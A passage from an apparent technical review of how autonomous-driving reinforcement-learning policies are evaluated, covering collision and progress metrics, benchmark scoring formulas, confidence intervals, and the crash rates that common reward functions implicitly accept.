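A car that stops just short of its destination gets no credit for goal reached but nearly full marks for route completion. Mean speed can hide a complete failure to make progress. In training, the policies TIRL-SAC and ChatScene-PPO had almost the same mean speed, but TIRL-SAC covered 14 metres per drive and ChatScene-PPO covered 672. At 15 km/h, 14 metres takes less than four seconds, so many of TIRL-SAC's drives probably ended almost as soon as they began. Stopping rules can end a drive early. Huang and colleagues, for example, stop a drive when the car is more than 3 metres from the centre of its lane.

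A policy can easily reduce collisions by making less progress. In *Automated Lane Change Strategy using Proximal Policy Optimization-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ye, Cheng and colleagues (2020) simulated cars that had to change lanes in dense traffic before a motorway exit. A rule-based driver that required a gap of 10 metres crashed in 7.1 per cent of attempts and succeeded in 90.5 per cent. With a larger required gap, it never crashed, but it made the lane change less than 70 per cent of the time.

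A progress-collision graph plots each policy as a point, with collision rate on the horizontal axis and progress on the vertical axis, so better policies lie towards the top left. One policy dominates another if it has no higher a collision rate and no less progress, and is strictly better on at least one of the two. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto frontier.

Distelzweig and colleagues tested five drivers among IDM cars in the 1,000 most interactive scenarios of BehaviorBench:

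| | At-fault collisions | Goals reached | Dominated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM, which follows its lane | 1.7% | 15.4% | yes |
| PDM, which picks the best of 15 rule-based plans | 1.7% | 24.8% | yes |
| SMART, which imitates human drivers | 14.3% | 34.0% | yes |
| PPO, trained by self-play | 4.0% | 80.2% | no |
| PDM+PPO, which turns to PPO when every PDM plan fails | 0.8% | 76.7% | no |

The hybrid, PDM+PPO, dominates the first three, so it is preferable to them however bad a crash is judged to be. In every 100 drives, PPO reaches 3.5 more goals than the hybrid but causes 3.2 more collisions, or nearly one extra collision for each extra goal reached. Most people would refuse that exchange, but that choice depends on how bad a collision is relative to a missed goal, which the graph doesn't show.

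A policy on the frontier is not necessarily a good one. On the test routes of Huang and colleagues, only three of the twelve policies are undominated if progress means reaching the destination. One of them, VLM-RM, had no collisions because it covered less than 4 metres per drive. A car that never moves and never crashes stays on the frontier unless another policy also avoids every collision and makes some progress.

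### Whose fault was it?

In the BehaviorBench figures above, PPO reached its goal in 80.2 per cent of drives, caused a collision in 4.0 per cent and left the road in 0.4 per cent. The other 15.4 per cent either ran out of time or ended in a collision that the benchmark attributed to another road user. The at-fault rate doesn't separate these two outcomes, which is a good reason to publish the total number of collisions as well.

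Benchmarks assign fault by simple geometric rules. The software checks whether either party was stationary, where the other party was relative to the tested car's heading, and sometimes whether the tested car was changing lanes. This is how three benchmarks decide whether the tested car was at fault:

| Situation | nuPlan | BehaviorBench | AETHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested car has stopped | no | no | no |
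| The other party has stopped | yes | yes | yes |
| The tested car drives into someone moving ahead | yes | yes | yes |
| Another vehicle hits it from behind | no | only during a lane change | no, if the other vehicle is faster |
| The contact is side-on | only at an intersection or across several lanes | only during a lane change | yes |

Distelzweig and colleagues count a car as stopped below 0.1 m/s. They treat another vehicle as ahead if it lies within a 60-degree cone in front of the car, and a frontal collision as at fault only if the gap is closing at more than 0.5 m/s. They count a lane change when the car overlaps at least two lanes and has drifted sideways by more than 0.3 metres. They require both because a car on a narrow or curved road may overlap two lanes without changing lane.

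Other benchmarks define fault and stopped cars differently. *nuReasoning* (2026), which tests planned trajectories in rare situations, counts the tested car as at fault for a side-on contact if it is outside the drivable area or across several lanes. The Autoware Foundation's *EPDMS metrics* treats a car as stopped only up to 0.05 m/s, so a car creeping at 0.07 m/s is moving under that rule but stationary in BehaviorBench.

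These rules can leave serious mistakes uncounted. Suppose the tested car pulls out to pass a stopped van, meets an oncoming vehicle and brakes to a standstill in the wrong lane. If the oncoming driver can't stop in time, all three benchmarks in the table classify the tested car as not at fault, because it was stationary on contact. If it had still been rolling at 1 m/s, all three would have classified it as at fault, even though the decision to pull out was equally bad in both cases.

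Under these rules, fault also doesn't depend on who had priority. If the tested car drives straight across a junction without giving way and another car hits its side, nuPlan and AETHER count the collision as the tested car's fault, but BehaviorBench doesn't, because the tested car wasn't changing lanes. If another driver runs a red light and the front of the tested car hits them, all three count the collision as the tested car's fault. BehaviorBench also counts every contact with a pedestrian or cyclist as the tested car's fault. Its pedestrians and cyclists replay recordings and can't react, so one of them may run into the tested car while it's waiting and add to its at-fault collisions.

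Despite these faults, the rules remove a lot of noise. Li and colleagues ran four driving networks through 656 pairs of drives in 55 scenes. One drive in each pair used log replay, and in the other the surrounding vehicles braked when something blocked their path.

| | Log replay | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | 113 | 139 |
| Other collisions | 195 | 9 |
| Total | 308 | 148 |

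Measured by total collisions, the networks seem to crash half as often in reactive traffic as under log replay, but their at-fault count rises slightly, by an amount that could be chance. Under log replay, 98 per cent of the excused collisions were rear-end crashes, and only 6 per cent followed braking harder than 4 m/s² by the tested car. So the rule mostly excused the tested car for being hit by replayed vehicles, and rarely for braking hard without warning.

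The simulator may cause some collisions. AETHER generates camera images from recordings, and the images get worse as the car moves away from the recorded route. Li and colleagues therefore mark each moment as trustworthy or not, based on how far the car is from that route. In reactive traffic, only 64 per cent of at-fault collisions happened at trustworthy moments. In the rest, the network may have crashed because the images were poor.

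### How hard was the impact?

Counting collisions gives a nudge in a car park the same weight as a head-on crash. The simplest measure of severity is the tested car's speed at impact, which Huang and colleagues report. This can mislead, because a stationary car hit by a lorry at 50 km/h has an impact speed of zero. The closing speed is more informative, and Delta-V also accounts for the vehicles' masses. nuPlan instead calculates the kinetic energy that the collision transfers, based on the first moment of contact. Kinetic energy is ½mv², so doubling the speed quadruples it.

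Severity can reverse a comparison based on counts. Huang and colleagues retrained some of their policies without any penalty for collisions. On the test routes, an earlier method of theirs, VLM-RL, averaged 0.13 collisions per drive at 4.59 km/h, and DriveVLM-RL averaged 0.20 at 0.69 km/h. The policy that crashed less often hit things almost seven times as fast, with about 44 times the energy for the same mass. (Both speeds are at or below walking pace.)

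An average impact speed should include only actual collisions and be reported with the number of collisions. In the main test, DriveVLM-RL had a mean impact speed of 1.75 km/h, compared with 10.09 km/h for VLM-RL. The results table lists an impact speed of zero for VLM-RM, which never hit anything, so a training run without collisions apparently enters the average as a zero. DriveVLM-RL's standard deviation of 3.02 km/h is consistent with two runs near zero and a third at about 5.2 km/h. Its lower mean may therefore come partly from counting a run without collisions as zero.

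### How certain is a collision rate?

Each drive in a test either ends in a collision or doesn't, so a collision rate has the same kind of uncertainty as an opinion poll. If k of n independent drives end in a collision, the estimated rate is p = k/n and its standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The range from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it is the 95 per cent confidence interval. If researchers repeated the test many times with new scenarios, about 95 per cent of such intervals would contain the true rate. (The formula works badly when there are only a few collisions.)

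Distelzweig and colleagues ran one network through the same 1,000 scenarios under two settings. It caused collisions in 3.7 per cent of scenarios with a high collision penalty and in 4.9 per cent with a penalty one-tenth as large. The standard errors are

√(0.037 × 0.963/1000) = 0.60 percentage points

√(0.049 × 0.951/1000) = 0.68 percentage points

so the intervals run from 2.5 to 4.9 per cent and from 3.6 to 6.2 per cent. For two independent sets of scenarios, the standard error of the difference is √(0.60² + 0.68²) = 0.91 points. The difference of 1.2 points then has an interval from −0.6 to 3.0. A third more collisions in a test of 1,000 scenarios could easily be luck. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of this size, researchers would need about 4,500 separate scenarios for each setting.

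The precision of a collision rate depends mainly on k, the number of collisions observed. When collisions are rare, the standard error is roughly 1/√k of the rate, so 37 collisions give a relative standard error of about 16 per cent, whether they come from 1,000 drives or a million. Estimating the rate to within ±20 per cent with 95 per cent confidence takes about 96 collisions.

Using the same scenarios for both settings can help a great deal. Some scenarios are hard for any driver, and a paired comparison removes this shared difficulty by looking only at the scenarios where the outcomes differ. Let b be the number of scenarios in which only the second policy crashes and c the number in which only the first does. The difference between the rates is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of

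√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The gain depends on how often both settings crash in the same scenario, which the published totals don't reveal. Here are three possibilities:

| Both crash | Only with the high penalty | Only with the low penalty | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | 49 | −0.6 to 3.0 points |
| 20 | 17 | 29 | −0.1 to 2.5 points |
| 30 | 7 | 19 | 0.2 to 2.2 points |

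Only the last case provides reasonable evidence that the lower penalty causes more collisions. Publishing the outcome of every scenario would let readers do this calculation themselves.

The formulas also assume the drives are independent. Li and colleagues used 55 scenes for all 656 pairs, so a difficult junction appears in the data many times. They allowed for this with a bootstrap, which draws 55 scenes at random with replacement, keeps all the drives from each scene together, recalculates the result, and repeats this many times. The at-fault rate changed by +0.04 between log replay and reactive traffic, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. Treating the drives as independent would have given an interval from about 0 to 0.08, which is too narrow.

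The same network can crash in one run of a scenario and not in the next. When Li and colleagues repeated their test without changing anything, the outcome switched in 5 to 6 per cent of drives. Their cars crashed in more than a fifth of drives, so fewer outcomes would probably switch in a test where crashes are rare.

### Differences between training runs

Training starts from random numbers, and two runs with the same reward can produce quite different driving policies. In Huang and colleagues' main test, three networks trained with DriveVLM-RL each drove ten routes. They averaged 0.20 collisions per drive, with a standard deviation of 0.26 between networks. Assuming one drive per route, the only collision counts that fit both figures are 0, 1 and 5. If only one network had been trained, the reported average could therefore have been 0, 0.1 or 0.5 collisions per drive.

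If the collision rates of m training runs have standard deviation s, the standard error of their mean is s/√m. With only three runs, the multiplier for a 95 per cent interval is 4.30 instead of 1.96, because three values give a poor estimate of the spread. DriveVLM-RL's interval is then 0.20 ± 0.66, which includes every possible collision rate up to 0.86. On the progress-collision graph, DriveVLM-RL and VLM-RL differ by three collisions, with 30 drives each.

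Driving one network through a million scenarios would measure that network very precisely, but it wouldn't show what the same reward function would produce in another training run. To show that one reward function leads to safer driving than another, researchers need several training runs with each. A company that wants to know whether a particular network is fit to drive can test that network alone.

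### No crashes yet

A test without any collisions gives an estimated rate of zero and a standard error of zero, which would imply certainty after a single safe drive. An upper bound is more useful. If the true crash probability is p, the chance of n safe drives in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

VLM-RM's 30 drives without a collision are compatible with a crash rate of almost 10 per cent per drive, even for drives of less than 4 metres. Any higher rate would have produced at least one crash in 30 drives more than 95 per cent of the time.

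A thousand drives without a crash bring the upper bound on the crash rate down to 0.3 per cent of drives, but benchmark drives are short. If each covers 80 metres, a thousand of them add up to 80 kilometres, and the bound is one crash per 27 kilometres, a rate at which a human driver would crash on many commutes.

The same arithmetic applies to miles on real roads. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an automated car has a lower rate, a company would have to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A thousand cars each driving 300 miles a day would need almost three years. If there were one fatal crash, the requirement would rise to about 470 million miles. Measuring the rate to within 20 per cent would require about 96 fatal crashes, or nearly 10 billion miles at the human rate, which would take the same fleet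 almost 90 years. The company also couldn't change its software during the test, since a new version may crash more or less often than the old one.

Reliable figures for less serious crashes require much less driving. For a type of crash that happens once every 500,000 miles, 1.5 million miles without one would be enough to show a lower rate.

Simulators can supply the distance quickly. Distelzweig and colleagues trained their networks for 100 billion steps of a tenth of a second, which took about 20 hours on eight graphics cards. At an average of 9 m/s, that is 56 million miles of driving. At the same simulation speed, 300 million miles would take four and a half days. The sampling error would then be tiny, but the crash rate would apply only to the simulator's roads and drivers.

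## How do benchmark scores weigh progress against safety?

A benchmark score combines collisions, progress and driving quality into one number, so it implicitly sets how much lost progress counts the same as a collision. Anyone can calculate that amount by finding an incomplete drive without a collision that earns the same score as a complete drive with one.

### The CARLA driving score

Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the current rules, the score for one route is

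driving score = R / (1 + c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + …)

where R is the percentage of the route that the car completes, n is the number of infractions of one type, and c is the coefficient for that type. The previous rules, in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, multiplied R by a fixed factor for each infraction.

| | Coefficient now | Score kept after one | Score kept under the old rules |
|---|---|---|---|
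| Hitting a pedestrian | 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.70 | 59% | 60% |
| Hitting a static object | 0.60 | 63% | 65% |
| Running a red light | 0.40 | 71% | 70% |
| Running a stop sign | 0.25 | 80% | 80% |

Completing a route with one vehicle collision now scores 58.8, the same as driving 58.8 per cent of it without infractions. Because the penalty is proportional, the collision lowers the score as much as leaving 412 metres of a one-kilometre route unfinished, or 4.1 kilometres of a ten-kilometre route.

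The two sets of rules differ much more when infractions accumulate. Suppose a car hits six vehicles at even intervals along a route. Under the old rules it scores 100 × 0.6⁶ = 4.7 for finishing, but 33.3 × 0.6² = 12 for stopping a third of the way along, after two crashes. Entrants noticed and began looking for the best moment to stop, so CARLA changed the formula in March 2025. The same car now scores 19 for finishing and 14 for stopping after two crashes. Under the new formula, if crashes come at a steady rate, driving further always raises the score.

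Stopping before one dangerous spot can still raise a car's expected score. A car with a clean record after 90 per cent of the route scores 90 if it stops there. If it continues with a probability p of hitting a vehicle once, its expected score is 100 − 41.2p, so stopping is better when p is above 24 per cent. But a car that has covered only half the route cleanly would score more by finishing, even if it were certain to hit another vehicle on the way.

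CARLA also penalises cars that fall behind the surrounding traffic, with a coefficient of up to 0.4 for each quarter of the route. A car that completes the route without a collision but gets the maximum penalty in every quarter scores 38, while one that completes it and keeps up with traffic but hits two vehicles scores 42.

### Gates and averages

The other three benchmarks multiply a weighted average by several pass-or-fail factors, or gates. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, describe nuPlan's closed-loop score as an average of progress, TTC, speed-limit compliance and comfort that drops to zero after a serious violation such as a collision. With the weights from nuPlan's scoring code, it is

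nuPlan = collision × road × direction × making progress × (5·progress + 5·TTC + 4·speed limit + 2·comfort) / 16

Each part of the score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. A car fails the progress gate if it covers only a small fraction of the distance the human driver covered.

NAVSIM uses nuPlan recordings but asks for only one four-second plan per scene. As *FlowR2A* (2026) explains, a controller then steers a simplified simulated car along the plan while the other vehicles replay their recordings. The result is the PDM score, or PDMS. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (2026) gives the formula for it and for the extended version, EPDMS:

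PDMS = collision × road × (5·progress + 5·TTC + 2·comfort) / 12

EPDMS = collision × road × direction × traffic lights × (5·progress + 5·TTC + 2·lane keeping + 2·history comfort + 2·extended comfort) / 16

History comfort accounts for the car's preceding motion, and extended comfort compares consecutive plans. EPDMS also ignores a failure if the human driver failed in the same way.

BehaviorBench makes arrival itself a gate:

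BehaviorBench = collision × road × goal reached × (0.5·lane alignment + 0.3·lane centring + 0.2·comfort)

In a weighted average, good marks for one thing make up for bad marks for another. If PDMS included collisions in the average with a weight of 5, a plan that crashed and failed on TTC, but was comfortable and made full progress, would keep 7/17, or 0.41. The gate reduces it to zero. (PDMS gives half marks for hitting a static object.)

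Within a single scene, a gate prevents a planner from making up for a crash with progress. But benchmarks average over many scenes, so better progress in other scenes can still offset the crash. The table shows how much progress this takes, assuming that every other part of the score is perfect and that each collision is with a vehicle and is the tested car's fault.

| | No progress | One crash | Crash probability that cancels out the last 10% of progress |
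|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA 2.1 | 0 | 59 | 24% |
| nuPlan | 0 | 0 | 3.1% |
| PDMS | 58 | 0 | 4.2% |
| EPDMS | 69 | 0 | 3.1% |
| BehaviorBench | 0 | 0 | no credit for partial progress |

PDMS gives two otherwise identical planners the same score if one makes 10 per cent less progress and the other crashes in 4.2 per cent of scenes. Each scene lasts four seconds, so this is one crash for every 96 seconds of driving. In nuPlan, where scenes last 15 seconds, the planners tie at one crash every eight minutes. Benchmark scenes are harder than ordinary driving, but a human driver who crashed at either rate would soon lose their licence.

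Scores also differ in how they treat a car that stays still. PDMS gives it more than half marks, so a risky plan must succeed at least 58 per cent of the time to be worth trying. BehaviorBench gives zero both to a car that never arrives and to one that always crashes, so a plan with any chance of arriving scores better on average than waiting, however likely a crash is.

### Equal scores for opposite driving

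Sisask and colleagues tested a Deep Sets network and a Transformer on CARLA's original test routes, under the old multiplicative penalties. CARLA reports infractions per kilometre.

| | Deep Sets | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 30 | 29 |
| Route completion | 56% | 84% |
| Average penalty multiplier | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Red lights run | 1.18 | 2.20 |
| Stop signs run | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Collisions with vehicles | 0.16 | 0.02 |
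| Collisions with static objects | 0.26 | 0.11 |

The Transformer gets much further and hits vehicles an eighth as often, but breaks more traffic rules. Under the old scoring rules, running three red lights reduced a score to 34 per cent, slightly lower than the 36 per cent for hitting two vehicles.

Many of these infractions were also harmless. Sisask and colleagues estimate that in about 84 per cent of the 110 red-light violations they inspected, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light changed. CARLA still counts this as a violation if the car isn't yet fully inside the junction. Of 117 stop-sign violations, 62 per cent happened when there was no other vehicle to give way to, and 14 per cent created a danger. Someone worried about crashes would readily choose the Transformer, even though its driving score is a point lower.

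Even the ranking of the two networks depends on the routes. The Deep Sets network scores higher on a second set of CARLA routes, 27 to 17, but lower on a third, 18 to 23.

### How a ranking reverses

Distelzweig and colleagues compared PDM, the rule-based planner, with policies trained by self-play using PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The traffic in all four tests consisted of IDM cars.

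| | Formula | PDM | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Val14: 1,118 mostly routine scenes | nuPlan | 92.1 | 67.2 |
| interPlan: 80 hand-designed scenes | nuPlan | 41.7 | 42.1 |
| 1,000 random Waymo scenes | BehaviorBench | 63.9 | 58.1 |
| 1,000 interactive Waymo scenes | BehaviorBench | 24.1 | 45.1 |

The contrast is largest between the first and last rows, but the formula, the scenes and the trained network all change between them. Distelzweig and colleagues trained a separate PPO policy on nuPlan maps for the nuPlan tests. The other two rows help separate these causes. Under nuPlan's formula, PDM's 25-point lead disappears in the harder scenes. Under BehaviorBench's formula, PDM wins in random scenes and loses in interactive ones, so changing the scenes alone can reverse the ranking.

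By design, PDM can't change lanes. The method for choosing interactive scenes halves a scene's difficulty rating if the car can reach its goal without a lane change or a turn, so it tends to select scenes that PDM is badly equipped for. PDM reaches its goal in only a quarter of these scenes and scores zero in the rest. PPO reaches its goal in four-fifths of them but causes more than twice as many collisions as PDM.

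Changing only the formula can also reverse the ranking for the same drives. PPO's comfort and lane-keeping are poor, so it scores about 0.59 on the averaged part of the BehaviorBench formula, against 0.95 for PDM. The full formula gives no marks to a car that fails to arrive. Without that rule, PDM would score about 92 in the interactive scenes and PPO about 57. These figures are approximate because they multiply published averages, but the gap is far too large for this to change the ranking.

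On Val14, PPO scores slightly higher than PDM on progress (92.3 against 90.3). It scores lower on TTC (62.5 against 93.8), comfort (39.2 against 94.7), driving direction and collisions. The gap in TTC and comfort accounts for roughly half the difference in the total score. The PPO policy's reward covered only arrival, collisions and leaving the road, so it didn't directly reward comfort. Jaeger and colleagues trained a policy with a reward closer to the benchmark's own criteria, and it scored 90.6 on Val14 in reactive traffic. So a policy may score low partly because the benchmark rewards things it wasn't trained to do.

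### When the score becomes the reward

If a benchmark score measures good driving, developers could train policies to maximize it. Jaeger and colleagues trained a policy in CARLA with a reward close to the benchmark's driving score. At each step, the reward is the percentage of the route covered in that step, multiplied by penalties for lesser violations such as speeding. A collision ends the drive and deducts one point. Their policy had a driving score of 64. Roach, an earlier method whose reward adds up many separate terms, scored 22. It sometimes learned to wait at green lights because it earned points for standing still at red ones.

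Jaeger and colleagues argue that the best possible policy under their reward is also the best under the driving score. This is true of a perfect drive, but the two formulas penalise mistakes differently. A crash with 5 per cent of the route left lowers the reward by about 6 points, ignoring discounting, because the car misses only the reward for the remaining distance and takes a one-point deduction. Under the driving score they used, hitting a vehicle lowers the score by up to 40 points and hitting a pedestrian by up to 50.

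Training on NAVSIM scores has produced mixed results. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, started with a network trained to imitate human driving. They then trained one copy on EPDMS directly. For another, they set separate targets for collisions, leaving the road and driving direction, and adjusted the penalties during training to meet them. These are the results on difficult recorded scenes:

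| | Before | Trained on EPDMS | Separate targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes with an at-fault collision | 4.7% | 10.3% | 4.3% |
| Scenes in which the car leaves the road | 21.1% | 20.0% | 7.2% |
| Progress | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| EPDMS | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.77 |

Training the network on EPDMS lowered its EPDMS score. It gained about 11 points of progress, which added roughly 3 points to the score, but the additional collisions took away about 5. The reward therefore didn't make the extra risks worthwhile, although the network at first seemed to have learned to take them for the sake of progress.

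Girgis and colleagues attribute the fall in EPDMS to the gates. Their training method draws several plans for the same scene and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every plan fails at least one gate, they all score zero and the network learns nothing from the scene. A plan that avoids a collision but clips the verge then scores no higher than one that collides. The test scenes were also harder than the training scenes, which may explain part of the fall.

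Even when training raises the score, driving can get worse in ways the score doesn't measure. PDMS doesn't account for driving direction. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) moved plans sideways into oncoming lanes without changing their speeds. In 42 matched pairs, the wrong-way plans covered an average of 8.8 metres against traffic, and their mean score differed from that of their counterparts by 0.00002.

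The same blind spot appears in trained networks. Zhu and colleagues compared versions of ReCogDrive, a driving model based on images and language, before and after reinforcement learning on PDMS. In the smaller version:

| | Imitation only | After training on PDMS |
|---|---|---|
| PDMS | 0.863 | 0.905 |
| EPDMS | 0.834 | 0.854 |
| Driving direction | 0.980 | 0.967 |
| Lane keeping | 0.860 | 0.802 |
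| Jitter in planned heading | 0.50 rad | 1.69 rad |

The planned path wobbles more than three times as much, but this has little effect on the score because the controller smooths the path before the software scores it. To check whether the gains depended on this controller, Zhu and colleagues ran the networks in 288 scenes with replanning every half-second. Training raised ReCogDrive's score from 0.58 to 0.80 with the controller, but lowered it from 0.69 to 0.45 when the simulated car followed each plan exactly. With the controller, another model, Qwen-Drive, left the road in 66 scenes before training and 27 after. Without the controller, the number rose from 26 to 111.

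A benchmark score can still be a useful training reward. NoRD, which chooses from a fixed set of trajectories taken from human driving, improved its PDMS from 0.74 to 0.85 and also did better on direction, lane keeping and jitter. These gains remained after the change of controller. Zhu and colleagues note that NoRD started from a lower score and so had more room to improve. In *DriveReward* (2026), training on a model's predictions of PDMS raised the driving score on Bench2Drive, a separate closed-loop benchmark, from 40.2 to 51.4.

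Developers also alter the score before they train on it, which changes the exchange rate. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-Drive*, add a bonus to PDMS of

EP × (2 − EP)

where EP is progress, but only for plans that pass on collisions, road, TTC and comfort. A plan with full progress then earns 2 instead of 1, while a plan with no progress still earns 0.58. The bold plan is now worth trying with up to a 71 per cent chance of a crash, compared with 42 per cent under plain PDMS. For the last tenth of progress, however, the acceptable probability falls from 4.2 to 2.6 per cent, since the bonus has almost levelled off and a crash would forfeit all of it. The same bonus therefore encourages a hesitant policy to take more risk and a fast one to take less.

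### One number or several?

A competition needs a ranking, and a formula fixed in advance prevents entrants from picking whichever measure suits them afterwards. Most training methods also need to reduce each plan or drive to a single number at some point. Anyone choosing between two policies has to weigh crashes against progress even without a total score, and a published formula at least lets others see the weights and object to them.

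The total score is a poor measure of risk-taking. A car that never crashes can lose 44 of nuPlan's 100 points by braking hard and failing the time-to-collision (TTC) check, and a reader who sees only the total may think the car is dangerous or slow. If a benchmark also reports the component scores, readers can apply their own weights, as in the calculation that reversed the BehaviorBench ranking. Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing the underlying measurements as well, because a pass on comfort doesn't show how those measurements vary below the threshold.

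The component scores also need careful definitions. PDMS assigns zero progress to any plan that fails on collisions or leaves the road, so a planner can raise its average progress just by failing less often. NoRD's reported progress rose in this way after training, although its plans had become slower and shorter. The share of its plans that passed rose by about 11 percentage points, while progress among the passing plans hardly changed.

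## How many crashes does a reward function accept?

Anyone with a reward function's formula can calculate how many crashes it accepts without training a policy. The calculation needs only the returns of a few imagined drives. Knox and colleagues proposed it as a check on the reward function itself, separate from how well an algorithm learns from that function.

### Crashing or staying parked

Their simplest test compares two drives. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer the second, so a sensible reward function should satisfy

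G(crash) < G(idle)

where G is the return and "idle" means parked.

Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka published a reward for driving through a roundabout in 2019. At 5 m/s, the speed that earns the most, their car gets 5 points every tenth of a second and loses 0.1 for the time taken. A collision costs 10 points, and leaving the lane costs 1. Knox and colleagues assumed a route of 125 metres, which takes 250 steps. A car that crashes halfway has a return of

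125 × 4.9 − 11 = 601.5

while a parked car loses 0.1 per step until the 50-second time limit and ends with −50. The collision penalty cancels about a fifth of a second of driving. Even a car that crashed immediately would lose only 11 points, so it would still beat the parked one.

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers. In one of the ten, collisions seemed impossible. Of the other nine, which date from 2017 to 2020, seven gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. The table shows two of those seven and the two that did not. CIRL, by Liang and colleagues, drives through simulated towns. Isele and colleagues trained a car to cross junctions, and LeTS-Drive, by Cai and colleagues, steers slowly through crowds.

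| | Parked | Crashes halfway | Arrives | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | −50 | 601.5 | 1,225 | no |
| CIRL | 0 | 16,900 | 36,000 | no |
| Isele and colleagues | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 | yes |
| LeTS-Drive | −120 | −2,342 | −31 | yes |

(The appendix by Knox and colleagues prints −516 for the LeTS-Drive crash, which leaves out most of the penalty for speed. Their final result for LeTS-Drive matches −2,342.)

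All seven rewards that failed give the car points during the drive, such as for speed or distance, and a car that crashes halfway keeps those points. The two that passed only deduct points during the drive.

A reward proportional to distance travelled causes problems even without crashes. It gives the same expected return to a policy that always stops exactly halfway and to one that completes half its trips and never starts the rest. Knox and colleagues would much prefer a taxi service that cancels half its trips to one that always drops them off halfway.

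### From returns to a crash rate

Passing this test only shows that the reward ranks a certain crash below staying parked. Real drives carry some probability of a crash, so the next step is to find the probability at which driving and staying parked have equal expected returns. Let p be the probability of arriving safely. Then

G(idle) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

and solving for p gives

p = (G(idle) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

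The indifference point, as a crash probability, is 1 − p. If the car crashes less often than that, driving has the higher expected return. For a reward that fails the first test, the formula gives a negative p, so driving scores higher even if every trip ends in a crash.

The reward of Isele and colleagues gives 1 point for arriving, and deducts 10 for a collision and 0.01 for every fifth of a second. With the returns in the table,

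p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835

so the reward accepts a crash in up to 16.5 per cent of attempts to cross the junction.

To compare this with human driving, Knox and colleagues converted it into distance. At the indifference point, the car completes p/(1 − p) trips for every trip that ends in a crash. The crash itself comes halfway along a route, which adds half a route length. Therefore

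km per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length in km

The junction route is about 20 metres long, so the reward of Isele and colleagues accepts one collision every 110 metres. LeTS-Drive, the strictest of the nine, has a p of 0.962 and a route of 40 metres, so it accepts one collision per kilometre.

Knox and colleagues compared these distances with crash rates for American drivers aged 16 and 17, the group with the most crashes per kilometre. They multiplied that rate by 37 to estimate the rate for drunk drivers of the same age. Since the law allows 16-year-olds to drive but forbids anyone to drive drunk, the two rates give a very rough idea of the risk American society tolerates. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that of the drunk teenagers. Even under LeTS-Drive's reward, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as they do would be acceptable.

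The comparison is somewhat unfair, but the unfairness would have to account for a factor of 2,000 even in the best case. The human figures include only crashes reported to the police, while a simulator counts every contact. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, and some routes were a single junction, where a kilometre of driving contains far more conflicts than a kilometre of ordinary road.

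The acceptable crash probability also depends on the time limit, because a parked car loses points until the drive ends. Isele and colleagues stopped a drive after 20 seconds at junctions with a clear view, but after 60 seconds where something blocked the view. With the longer limit, a parked car loses 3 points instead of 1. If the other returns stay the same, this raises the acceptable crash probability from 16.5 to 35 per cent. With a limit above 202 seconds, the reward would also fail the first test, because a parked car would lose more than one that crashed.

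### Two recent rewards

Newer rewards are often much simpler. With the +1 for arriving and −1 for crashing that Cornelisse and colleagues use, a parked car scores 0, so without discounting

p = (0 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 0.5

This reward passes the first test, which most of the older ones failed, but it still accepts a crash in every second drive.

For any reward that gives 1 for arriving, −C for crashing and 0 for everything else, the formulas reduce to

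acceptable crash probability = 1 / (1 + C)

route lengths per collision = C + 0.5

The simple reward that Distelzweig and colleagues used in BehaviorBench gives 1 for reaching the goal and deducts 0.5 + 0.1v for a collision, where v is the car's speed in metres per second.

| | Penalty, C | Acceptable crash probability | Route lengths per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornelisse and colleagues | 1 | 50% | 1.5 |
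| BehaviorBench at 5 m/s | 1 | 50% | 1.5 |
| BehaviorBench at 10 m/s | 1.5 | 40% | 2 |
| BehaviorBench at 20 m/s | 2.5 | 29% | 3 |

In a scene with 80 metres of driving, two route lengths per collision means a crash every 160 metres.

These figures leave out discounting. Knox and colleagues also left it out for all nine rewards, because they regard it as an aid to training rather than part of the task. Including it makes the reward of Cornelisse and colleagues stricter. In a drive of 3.8 seconds, the average for their plain policies, their discount of 0.99 per tenth of a second makes arriving worth 0.68 and crashing halfway worth −0.83, so the acceptable crash probability falls from 50 to 45 per cent. In a one-minute drive it would be below 5 per cent, because the crash comes 30 seconds before the arrival and discounting shrinks its penalty much less. Discounting encouraged the car to pull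 out in the example of the stopped van because the alternative there was to arrive later, whereas here the alternative is never to leave.

The calculation also assumes that a crash prevents the car from arriving. This is true in BehaviorBench, where the simulator removes any car that collides. But Cornelisse and colleagues measure how often cars reach their goals "regardless of whether a collision or off-road event occurred", which suggests that a car can continue after a crash. If it can also receive the +1 for arriving during training, a drive with one crash scores 0, the same as staying parked, so any chance of arriving without a crash would make driving the better choice.

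### What would a stricter reward look like?

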